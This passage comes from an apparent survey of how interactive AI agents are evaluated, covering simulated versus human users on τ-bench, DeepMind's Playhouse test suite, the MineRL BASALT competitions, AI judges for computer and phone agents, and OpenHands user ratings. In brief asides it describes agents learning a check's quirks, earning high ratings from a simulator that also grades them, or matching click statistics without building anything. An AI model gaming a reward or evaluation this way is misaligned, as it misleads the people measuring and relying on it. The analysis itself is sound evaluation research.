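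This also affects the comparison between 63.6% and 77.8%, because both figures come from the automatic check. By that measure, the agent reaches the expected database state more easily with simulators, which isn't quite the same as satisfying the customer more easily.

Simulated users weren't a good substitute for people's opinions either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than participants did, by 55% of the scale, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete.

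### How far the τ-bench result reaches

The participants were playing customers from an instruction sheet, and may have misread details a real customer would know, such as which suitcase she wants to return. Some of the agent's failures with people may therefore be artefacts of the study. The study may also have hidden some failures, because an AI judge removed conversations in which participants hadn't played their roles well enough, and some of those participants may have been careless in the way real customers are. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

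All the participants lived in the United States, and nearly all spoke mainly English. Repeating part of the analysis with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a similar ranking of five simulators, but no people talked to that agent. Later audits found faults in some of τ-bench's tasks and in its reward. These faults matter more for the exact success rates than for the comparison, because everyone faced the same tasks.

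*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the main conclusion. In the study, people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers in 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The simulated customers used polite words in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. On the benchmark's full set of 115 shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, a gap that would normally look like real progress if it separated two agents.

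The simulators seemed to make some tasks too easy and others too hard. On tasks that the agent had completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39% of American participants. On tasks where it had failed all five runs, it succeeded with 31%. The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of that second result. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the agent probably failed some of these tasks by chance.

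The simulators' success rates were also a worse guide to the experience of participants who spoke African American Vernacular English than of those who spoke Standard American English. The agent succeeded with 39.4% of the African American Vernacular English speakers and 50.6% of the Standard American English speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 33.4% and 52.1%, though only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with simulators would have no way to see this gap in success rates.

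Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24%. With simulated users, the figures were 40% and 49%. Developers who study only simulated failures may therefore focus on the agent's own errors and neglect its ability to recover from customers' misunderstandings, which were the more common problem with people.

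### Simulators that learn from real users

An unrealistic simulated user does more damage in training than in testing, because the agent adapts to it. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators, keeping the AI judges and everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The judges scored each resulting assistant from 0 to 100 when paired with each simulator.

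| Tested with | Before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

The assistant trained with the role-player did very well with the role-player but much less well with the other simulator. In a later test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. They preferred the role-player's assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the WildChat simulator's assistant to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the role-player's assistant 57% of the time.

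Giving the role-player a real opening message and a personality helped on a separate benchmark, but it still did worse than the WildChat simulator. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, whereas a larger WildChat simulator produced a better assistant. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on the user.

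This simulator worked well, but UserLM-8B, trained in much the same way, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, probably because the tasks differ. A τ-bench customer has to keep to a detailed script of names, order numbers and conditions, while someone who wants help with a blog post can say almost anything. A simulator that suits one kind of conversation may therefore be useless for another.

Newer simulators are designed to learn more than users' wording. *TRACER* (2026) rewards a simulator for following the course of a real dialogue from start to finish. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, use a dataset in which people explained why they had sent each message and what they thought of the replies. They also train their simulator to show 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with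 it averaged 29.5 points across nine simulators they had not encountered in training, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This result is encouraging, although the test included no human users.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also uses the simulator's own ratings as the assistant's reward. On a benchmark of real users' requests, this worked better than a separate judge, and it took much less computation. But the same model both simulates the user and rates the assistant, so an assistant that finds a way to get high ratings from that model faces no other check.

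Training an agent with a more difficult simulated user doesn't necessarily make it better. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, hid random sentences of a simulated customer's replies from the agent, as if the line had cut out. With 40% of sentences hidden, the success rate of an agent trained on complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. An agent trained with 40% of sentences hidden did no better in the same test, at 39.2%, and did worse than the first agent when replies were complete. Telling agents to ask more questions didn't help either.

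The agent did better when it wrote down what it still needed to know before each action, and training compared actions taken in similar situations. These changes raised the smaller model's success rate on booking tasks with hidden sentences from 72.0% to 76.8%. However, repeated runs of a single set-up elsewhere in the study differed by up to 6.1 percentage points.

### Ranking agents cheaply

The best defence of simulators is that developers often need to know only which of two agents is better, not exactly how often each will succeed with people. If a simulator adds ten percentage points to every agent's success rate, the ranking stays the same. Simulated tests are also fast and repeatable, and Zhou and colleagues themselves consider them valuable for broad comparisons.

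Neither τ-bench study tests this defence, because people talked to only one agent in each. *AutoSim* (2026), which simulates people using conversational search, provides some evidence. It compared its ranking of 12 search systems with one from the US standards agency NIST. The two rankings had a *Kendall's τ* (the share of pairs placed in the same order minus the share placed in opposite orders) of 0.66, which means they agreed on about 55 of the 66 pairs. With so few systems, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90. In a slightly larger comparison, the simulator placed one strong system 10th of 14, while NIST placed it 3rd. The agreement also came mainly from the model's ability to judge whether a search result was relevant, not from realistic user behaviour. It held where the systems clearly differed in quality, but developers often have to choose between two versions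 that are nearly as good as each other.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tests a simulator partly by comparing its ranking of agents with a reference ranking. The simulator's ranking is based on how often the simulated user accepts, corrects or rejects what each agent does. In the paper's own application, the reference ranking comes from real users' reactions. However, the same AI judge labels both the real and the simulated reactions, so a bias in the judge could make the two rankings look more alike than they are.

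A simulator is least trustworthy for ranking agents when one of them has trained with it or with something similar. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 when tested with the role-player, although people clearly preferred one of them. A ranking can even reverse without such training. Among the shop agents at the start of this section, the one that never asks questions looks best when simulated customers volunteer everything. The defence therefore holds for agents that differ in general competence, but not for agents that differ mainly in how they deal with vague or impatient people.

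Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. The closer the agents are in performance, the larger that set must be. With success rates around 65%, an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference requires roughly 160 human conversations per agent, while a 5-point difference requires about 1,400.

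## Measuring an agent without a reward function

Designers who lack a trusted reward function also lack a trusted score for their agent. If they train it with a reward model, a rising reward might mean that the agent is improving or that it has found behaviour the model scores too highly. Designers therefore need at least one measure that is not used in training, because a measure is no longer an independent test once an agent has trained on it, as the Playhouse team's scripted probe tasks showed.

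### Four measures of the same agents

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares four ways of scoring the agents that DeepMind built for the Playhouse. In *interactive evaluation*, people give the agent instructions live and judge whether it succeeds. This comes closest to the agents' purpose, so the researchers judged the other three methods against it. *Prediction loss* measures how well an agent predicts what people did in recordings it has not trained on. *Scripted probe tasks* score the agent with hand-written checks. In the *Standardised Test Suite*, the agent takes over partway through a recorded human episode, and people judge a video of what it does next.

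| Measure | Human time per agent | Rank correlation with interactive evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | none | 0.46 |
| Scripted probe tasks | none, once someone has written the checks | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | about 30 hours | 0.81 |
| Interactive evaluation | about 180 hours | |

The time for interactive evaluation comes from about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent. The suite took less than a sixth as long.

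To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers put the agents in order on each measure. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and there are *n* agents with no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

With a correlation of 0.81 and 19 agents (about the number in this comparison), even the best substitute, the suite, typically ranks an agent 3.4 places away from its live rank. The typical difference is 4.6 places for the probe tasks, 5.7 for prediction loss and 7.7 for a random order.

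The correlations are also uncertain because so few agents were compared. The true value could plausibly be from 0.55 to 0.93 for the suite, and from 0.26 to 0.85 for the probe tasks. The suite is probably the better guide, but there are too few data to be sure. The team had also deliberately handicapped some of the agents highlighted in the comparison, such as one without vision and one trained on a sixteenth of the data. Telling those agents apart from the rest is easier than choosing between two good designs.

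Prediction loss did worst partly because it gives every step the same weight, as behavioural cloning does. It can identify a very poor agent, but the strong agents all had similar losses.

### Taking over a recorded episode

One scenario in the suite has the instruction "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". The test works as follows:

1. The researchers choose scenarios from a month of human recordings that they have kept out of training. They picked ten in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects and answering yes-or-no questions, with a range of difficulty.
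2. The software restores the original room and replays the start of the episode. The agent sees what the human solver saw, and the software makes it repeat the solver's actions.
3. At a chosen moment, such as when the instruction arrives, the agent takes control for a fixed time.
4. The agent attempts each scenario ten times, because its policy chooses actions partly at random. This produces 1,600 recordings per agent.
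5. People watch the recordings and mark the first moment of success or failure. The agent's score is the percentage of successes.

In the candle scenario, one agent picked up a pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. The second agent had evidently learned to handle objects and recognise yellow candles but not to follow the whole instruction, which a researcher can see at once from the video.

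Scoring each category separately also shows differences that an overall average would hide. The agent without vision did reasonably well at answering questions, where it could guess common answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions.

The suite let the team evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer raters. It also let them test agents too slow to interact with people in real time. The team's largest agent was one of these, so they couldn't confirm its high score with live evaluation.

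If raters are right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures, roughly their accuracy on reference episodes, an agent with a true success rate of *p* will score

0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

True rates of 50% and 70% then become scores of 50% and 66%. These errors shrink the gap between agents by a fifth but don't change their order, unless raters make more mistakes about some agents than others.

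### Easier instructions for weaker agents

Interactive evaluation has a bias that the suite avoids. People tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents. Suppose they do this to an exaggerated degree:

| Agent | Success on easy instructions | Success on hard instructions | Share of instructions that are easy | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% | 40% | 80% | 72% |
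| Stronger | 90% | 60% | 40% | 72% |

The stronger agent is better at both kinds of instruction, yet the two agents get the same overall score. The suite can't produce this result because it gives every agent the same instructions. But the suite's correlation of 0.81 is with the live scores, which are an imperfect standard, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in those scores.

Live scores also vary because people choose what to ask for and don't all judge alike. The same person's scores can change from one session to the next.

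Human players were an unreliable benchmark too. They succeeded at the suite's scenarios only about 73% of the time on average, although experts could reach nearly 100%. To find out why, the researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures.

| Reason for the failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
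| The player couldn't control the avatar | 2 |
| The rater was too strict | 15 |
| The player's answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

Some raters failed a player for typing an unnecessary message, or for laying potted plants on their sides when asked to arrange them in a row. Other disputes were about whether an object was pink. The researchers attribute the 41 failures in the last three rows to the rating rather than the playing. If those 41 attempts had counted as successes, the human average would have been about 84% (73 + 0.41 × 27).

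The team's best agents had roughly reached the 73% average. This is progress, but calling them "human-level" would be misleading, because many of the human failures came from people who hadn't tried or from raters who were hard to please.

### Conversations the suite can't test

After the agent takes over, the setter does nothing. If the agent asks which candle the setter means, it gets no answer, and it can't hand the setter anything. The suite therefore can't test two-way dialogue, which is a serious gap in a test of interactive agents.

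The researchers suggest splitting a recorded conversation into several scenarios and testing one reply in each. But every scenario would begin with a human solver's remarks, so the agent would never have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier remarks. A learned setter could respond to the agent, but the score would then depend on how realistic that setter was.

The suite also needs software that can restore a room exactly. A real kitchen can't be reset this way, though a chat transcript can.

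Repeated use of the suite also creates a risk that designers will gradually select changes that help with its 160 scenarios in particular, even if no agent trains on them. The team evaluated more than 500 agents with the suite and kept using the scores to improve its designs. It planned to add new versions over time, which would reduce this problem, and to keep scoring agents on the old ones for comparison.

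### The BASALT competitions

Researchers outside DeepMind couldn't use the Playhouse suite, because the company had not released its environment, data or rating tools. The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions of 2021 and 2022 provided an open test of similar methods in the video game Minecraft.

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, explain that ordinary game benchmarks are a poor test of learning from people because the environments themselves reveal much of the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so an agent driven only by curiosity can score well without seeing a reward. In a simulated hopping task, an agent that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because most of the task was to stay upright. By contrast, Minecraft players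 pursue many goals, so an agent can't infer from the game alone which one to pursue.

The competitions had four tasks, with these time limits in 2022:

- find a cave (3 minutes);
- make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it (5 minutes);
- build an animal pen beside a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it (5 minutes);
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village (12 minutes).

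Teams received recordings of people doing each task, but no reward function. They could use almost any method, as long as they didn't extract extra data from the game. Human judges then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill converted these choices into a skill estimate for each agent, much like a chess rating, along with a measure of uncertainty. To combine the tasks, the organisers converted each rating *x* to

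(*x* − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings for that task, and averaged the results. The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from counting heavily when all the agents perform alike.

### What the winners wrote by hand

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang et al., 2022) and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) describe the winning entries. Scores from different years are not comparable, because each score depends on the other agents in the competition.

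| Entry | Score | Learned from data | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS, 1st in 2021 | 0.67 | Navigation, and recognition of scenes such as caves and water | The order of steps, and most actions other than navigation |
| obsidian, 2nd in 2021 | 0.61 | The whole policy, by imitation | A simplified set of actions, and a rule for when to stop |
| NotYourRL, 3rd in 2021 | 0.55 | The whole policy, by imitation | A simplified set of actions |
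| GoUp, 1st in 2022 | 0.73 | Navigation, and recognition of caves, animals and flat ground | The order of steps, and how to build pillars, walls and doors |
| UniTeam, 2nd in 2022 | 0.13 | A way to find the most similar moment in a recording and copy what the player did | Rules for when to search again |
| voggite, 3rd in 2022 | 0.06 | A policy cloned with extra weight on rare actions | Changes of behaviour after key actions, such as pouring water |

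Both first-place teams combined learning with scripts. KAIROS's program ended the cave task when its image classifier indicated with high confidence that the agent was in a cave. GoUp built houses with fixed sequences of actions. KAIROS won because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its average on the other three tasks was about −0.05, compared with 0.74 for the team obsidian.

Learning from comparisons did poorly. In 2021, NotYourRL trained a reward model but generated the comparisons automatically to save time. Human clips always ranked above the agent's, for instance, and later clips ranked above earlier ones. The model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy, but training on its reward brought no visible improvement, so the team left it out. In 2022, KAIROS and another team, KABasalt, built systems to learn from people's comparisons. They scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly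 below the organisers' simple cloning agent at −0.32.

These results reflect what small teams could build in a few months more than they reflect the limits of the methods. When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents in 2022, they allowed at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks, far less of both than the Playhouse team had.

The success of scripts also shows a weakness in the test. The judges rightly preferred a house built by a script to a learned agent's poor attempt, but GoUp's house-building script would be useless for a fifth task, such as building a bridge. The organisers recognised this problem and awarded separate prizes for interesting research. Such scripts would be much less useful in a test whose tasks stayed secret until the agents were finished.

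The ratings were noisy, too. In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw, and the organisers thought repeating the evaluation might have changed the order of the top three. In 2022, 65 judges supplied 3,049 valid comparisons, after the organisers removed 417 poor ones. Draws fell to 28–44%, depending on the task, though the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges. Two expert human players scored 2.17 and 2.43, so their lead over GoUp was much too large to be noise.

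*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) turned the competition into a permanent benchmark. Its published videos and comparisons let a new agent compete against 17 earlier players without anyone repeating the original 273 hours of judging. The final evaluation still requires human judges, but simple statistics can help before then. For example, people right-click about 180 times while building a house, so an agent that never right-clicks has probably built nothing. However, an agent trained to match that number could click without building anything.

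### From human raters to AI judges

Later Minecraft benchmarks include MCU, which *MineExplorer* (2026) describes as having automatic evaluation. The Playhouse team also hoped to automate its raters' work. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues trained the vision-language model Flamingo on 546,887 human-labelled Playhouse episodes. The model takes clips about seven seconds long and answers questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" An episode counts as a success if the model answers yes for any clip. This worked better on unfamiliar kinds of instruction than a detector designed specially for the Playhouse.

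The rule makes longer episodes more likely to pass by mistake. If the model wrongly outputs "yes" for 2% of clips, a failed episode with ten clips has an 18% chance of passing (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming independent errors.

Benchmarks for agents that use websites, phones and computers now often rely on general-purpose models as judges, but the early results were discouraging. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI judges against expert labels for 1,302 episodes of agents using websites. None had an overall *precision* above 70%, so at least 30% of the episodes that each judge passed were failures.

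The benchmarks' hand-written checks had the opposite weakness, with a precision of 84% but a recall of only 56%. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) found a similar pattern in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate desktop software. Every episode that OSWorld's scripts passed was a real success, but two reviewers found 37 and 35 successes among the episodes the scripts had rejected. In some of these, the agent had completed the task in a way the scripts didn't cover.

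### Better judges for web agents

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) introduces a much stricter judge, the Universal Verifier. It writes a rubric from the task alone, because a model that sees what the agent did while writing the rubric tends to invent criteria to suit that behaviour. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, instead of looking at all of them together or only at the last few. Separate steps check for side effects the user didn't request, such as buying a warranty along with a product, and decide whether the user would consider the task done.

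On two sets of human-labelled episodes, the Universal Verifier marked 1% and 8% of the failures as successes. An older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark did so for 45% and 60%. Giving the older judge the same underlying model reduced these figures to 10% and 28%, so both the model and the design mattered. The Universal Verifier's strictness also led it to reject nearly a third of the real successes.

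Its agreement with people was about as high as their agreement with each other. The researchers measured this with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement (kappa) was only moderate, at 0.58 between the verifier and people and 0.53–0.57 between people. These scores reflect both how hard the episodes are to judge and how good the verifier is. After reading the verifier's reasons, people changed 16.6% of their own verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers say people had missed these failures the first time, though some people may have deferred to a confidently worded explanation.

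The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's apparent ability. On WebVoyager's tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded 90.6% of the time according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier. For Fara-7B, a small agent, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. The gap between the two agents was about twice as large under the stricter judge, at 33 percentage points instead of 16.

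### How definite the question is

Reported agreement between AI judges and people varies widely. *GDPval* (2025) covers professional work, *iOSWorld* (2026) and *iPrefBench* (2026) cover phone agents, *CUA-Universe* (2026) covers agents that operate computers, and *MKA* (2026) covers professional tasks that combine text with other media.

| Test | What the AI judge decides | Agreement with people |
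|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Which of two pieces of work is better | 66% |
| *iOSWorld* | Whether a phone task succeeded | 89% |
| *iPrefBench* | Whether a phone task succeeded | 97% |
| *CUA-Universe* | Whether a computer task fully succeeded | 97% |
| *MKA* | Whether the work meets a specific criterion | 96% |

Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the questions judges were asked. The criteria in *MKA* concern things like calculated values and required fields, and human experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. In *GDPval*, experts compared whole pieces of work and agreed only 71% of the time, so the AI judge's 66% is just five percentage points below the human rate. High agreement on definite criteria doesn't show that the criteria cover everything a user wanted.

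*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found the same pattern within single episodes. People labelled each step of an agent's work on 305 long computer tasks. The best AI judge scored 94 out of 100 at recognising when the agent had completed part of a task, close to people's 98. It was much worse than people at recognising whether a step made progress (75 against 94) and whether that part of the task was possible at all (62 against 92), which can require knowing about a menu the agent never opened.

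### When a judge both trains and tests

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 AI judges, made by combining six judging methods with five models, on 931 episodes of agents using phones. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. This agreement rate can't be compared directly with the AI judges' accuracy, which was measured against the final labels. If annotators' errors were independent, each annotator would have matched the final label about 94% of the time (0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.89), above the best AI judge's 91%.

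Changing the judge could move an agent by up to 13 places in the rankings, but the most accurate judge ranked the agents almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.97. In the hardest cases, judges based on GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successes, often because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot. Judges based on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, mostly accepted failures, such as when an agent found a car park but not the nearest one.

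The researchers then used three AI judges, and a hand-written check, as rewards for training a phone agent.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy of the reward | Agent's success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written check | 94.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.8% | 39.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. But the agent in the first row was trained on the same hand-written check that measured success at the end, so some of its nine-point lead may come from learning the check's quirks. The comparison among the three AI judges doesn't have this problem, because none of them did the final scoring.

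*CUA-Universe* raises the same concern more directly, since one AI judge both selects the episodes for training and provides the benchmark's main score. When people checked 480 episodes that the judge had accepted, they found 475 full successes and five partial ones. This is strong evidence that the training data were clean, but weaker evidence that the judge scores the trained agents accurately, because training on its choices may shift their behaviour towards whatever it overrates. A human check of the trained agents' episodes would show whether that had happened.

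### Ratings from people with work to do

Interactive evaluation can now use ratings from an agent's actual users. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied 15,000 people who used OpenHands, a programming agent, for their own work. After each piece of work, the software asked the user for a rating from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, or 1,747 of more than 36,000.

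To make use of the rest, the researchers trained a model to predict ratings from features such as the user's mood and whether the agent had uploaded its finished code. They then estimated average satisfaction as

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions),

where λ controls how much weight the predictions get. Suppose λ = 1 and the rated sessions average 4.10 stars. If the model predicts 4.00 for those sessions and 3.95 for the unrated ones, the estimate is 4.10 + 3.95 − 4.00 = 4.05. The model's ratings are 0.10 too low in the rated sessions, but a consistent error like this cancels out. In the researchers' comparisons of agent designs, the method made confidence intervals about 40% narrower than ratings alone.

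The correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike. They were similar on most features, but users who gave ratings had sent more messages. If people who leave quickly are also less satisfied than the model predicts, the estimate will be too high. Users also choose their own tasks, so the bias from giving weaker agents easier work could return if users get to know an agent. Most users contributed only one session, which limits that risk.

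As in the τ-bench study, people's judgements didn't match benchmark scores. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven programming benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of seven groups of tasks. That is close to an even split, so it doesn't show a clear overall preference for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5 didn't lead consistently among users as it had on the benchmarks.
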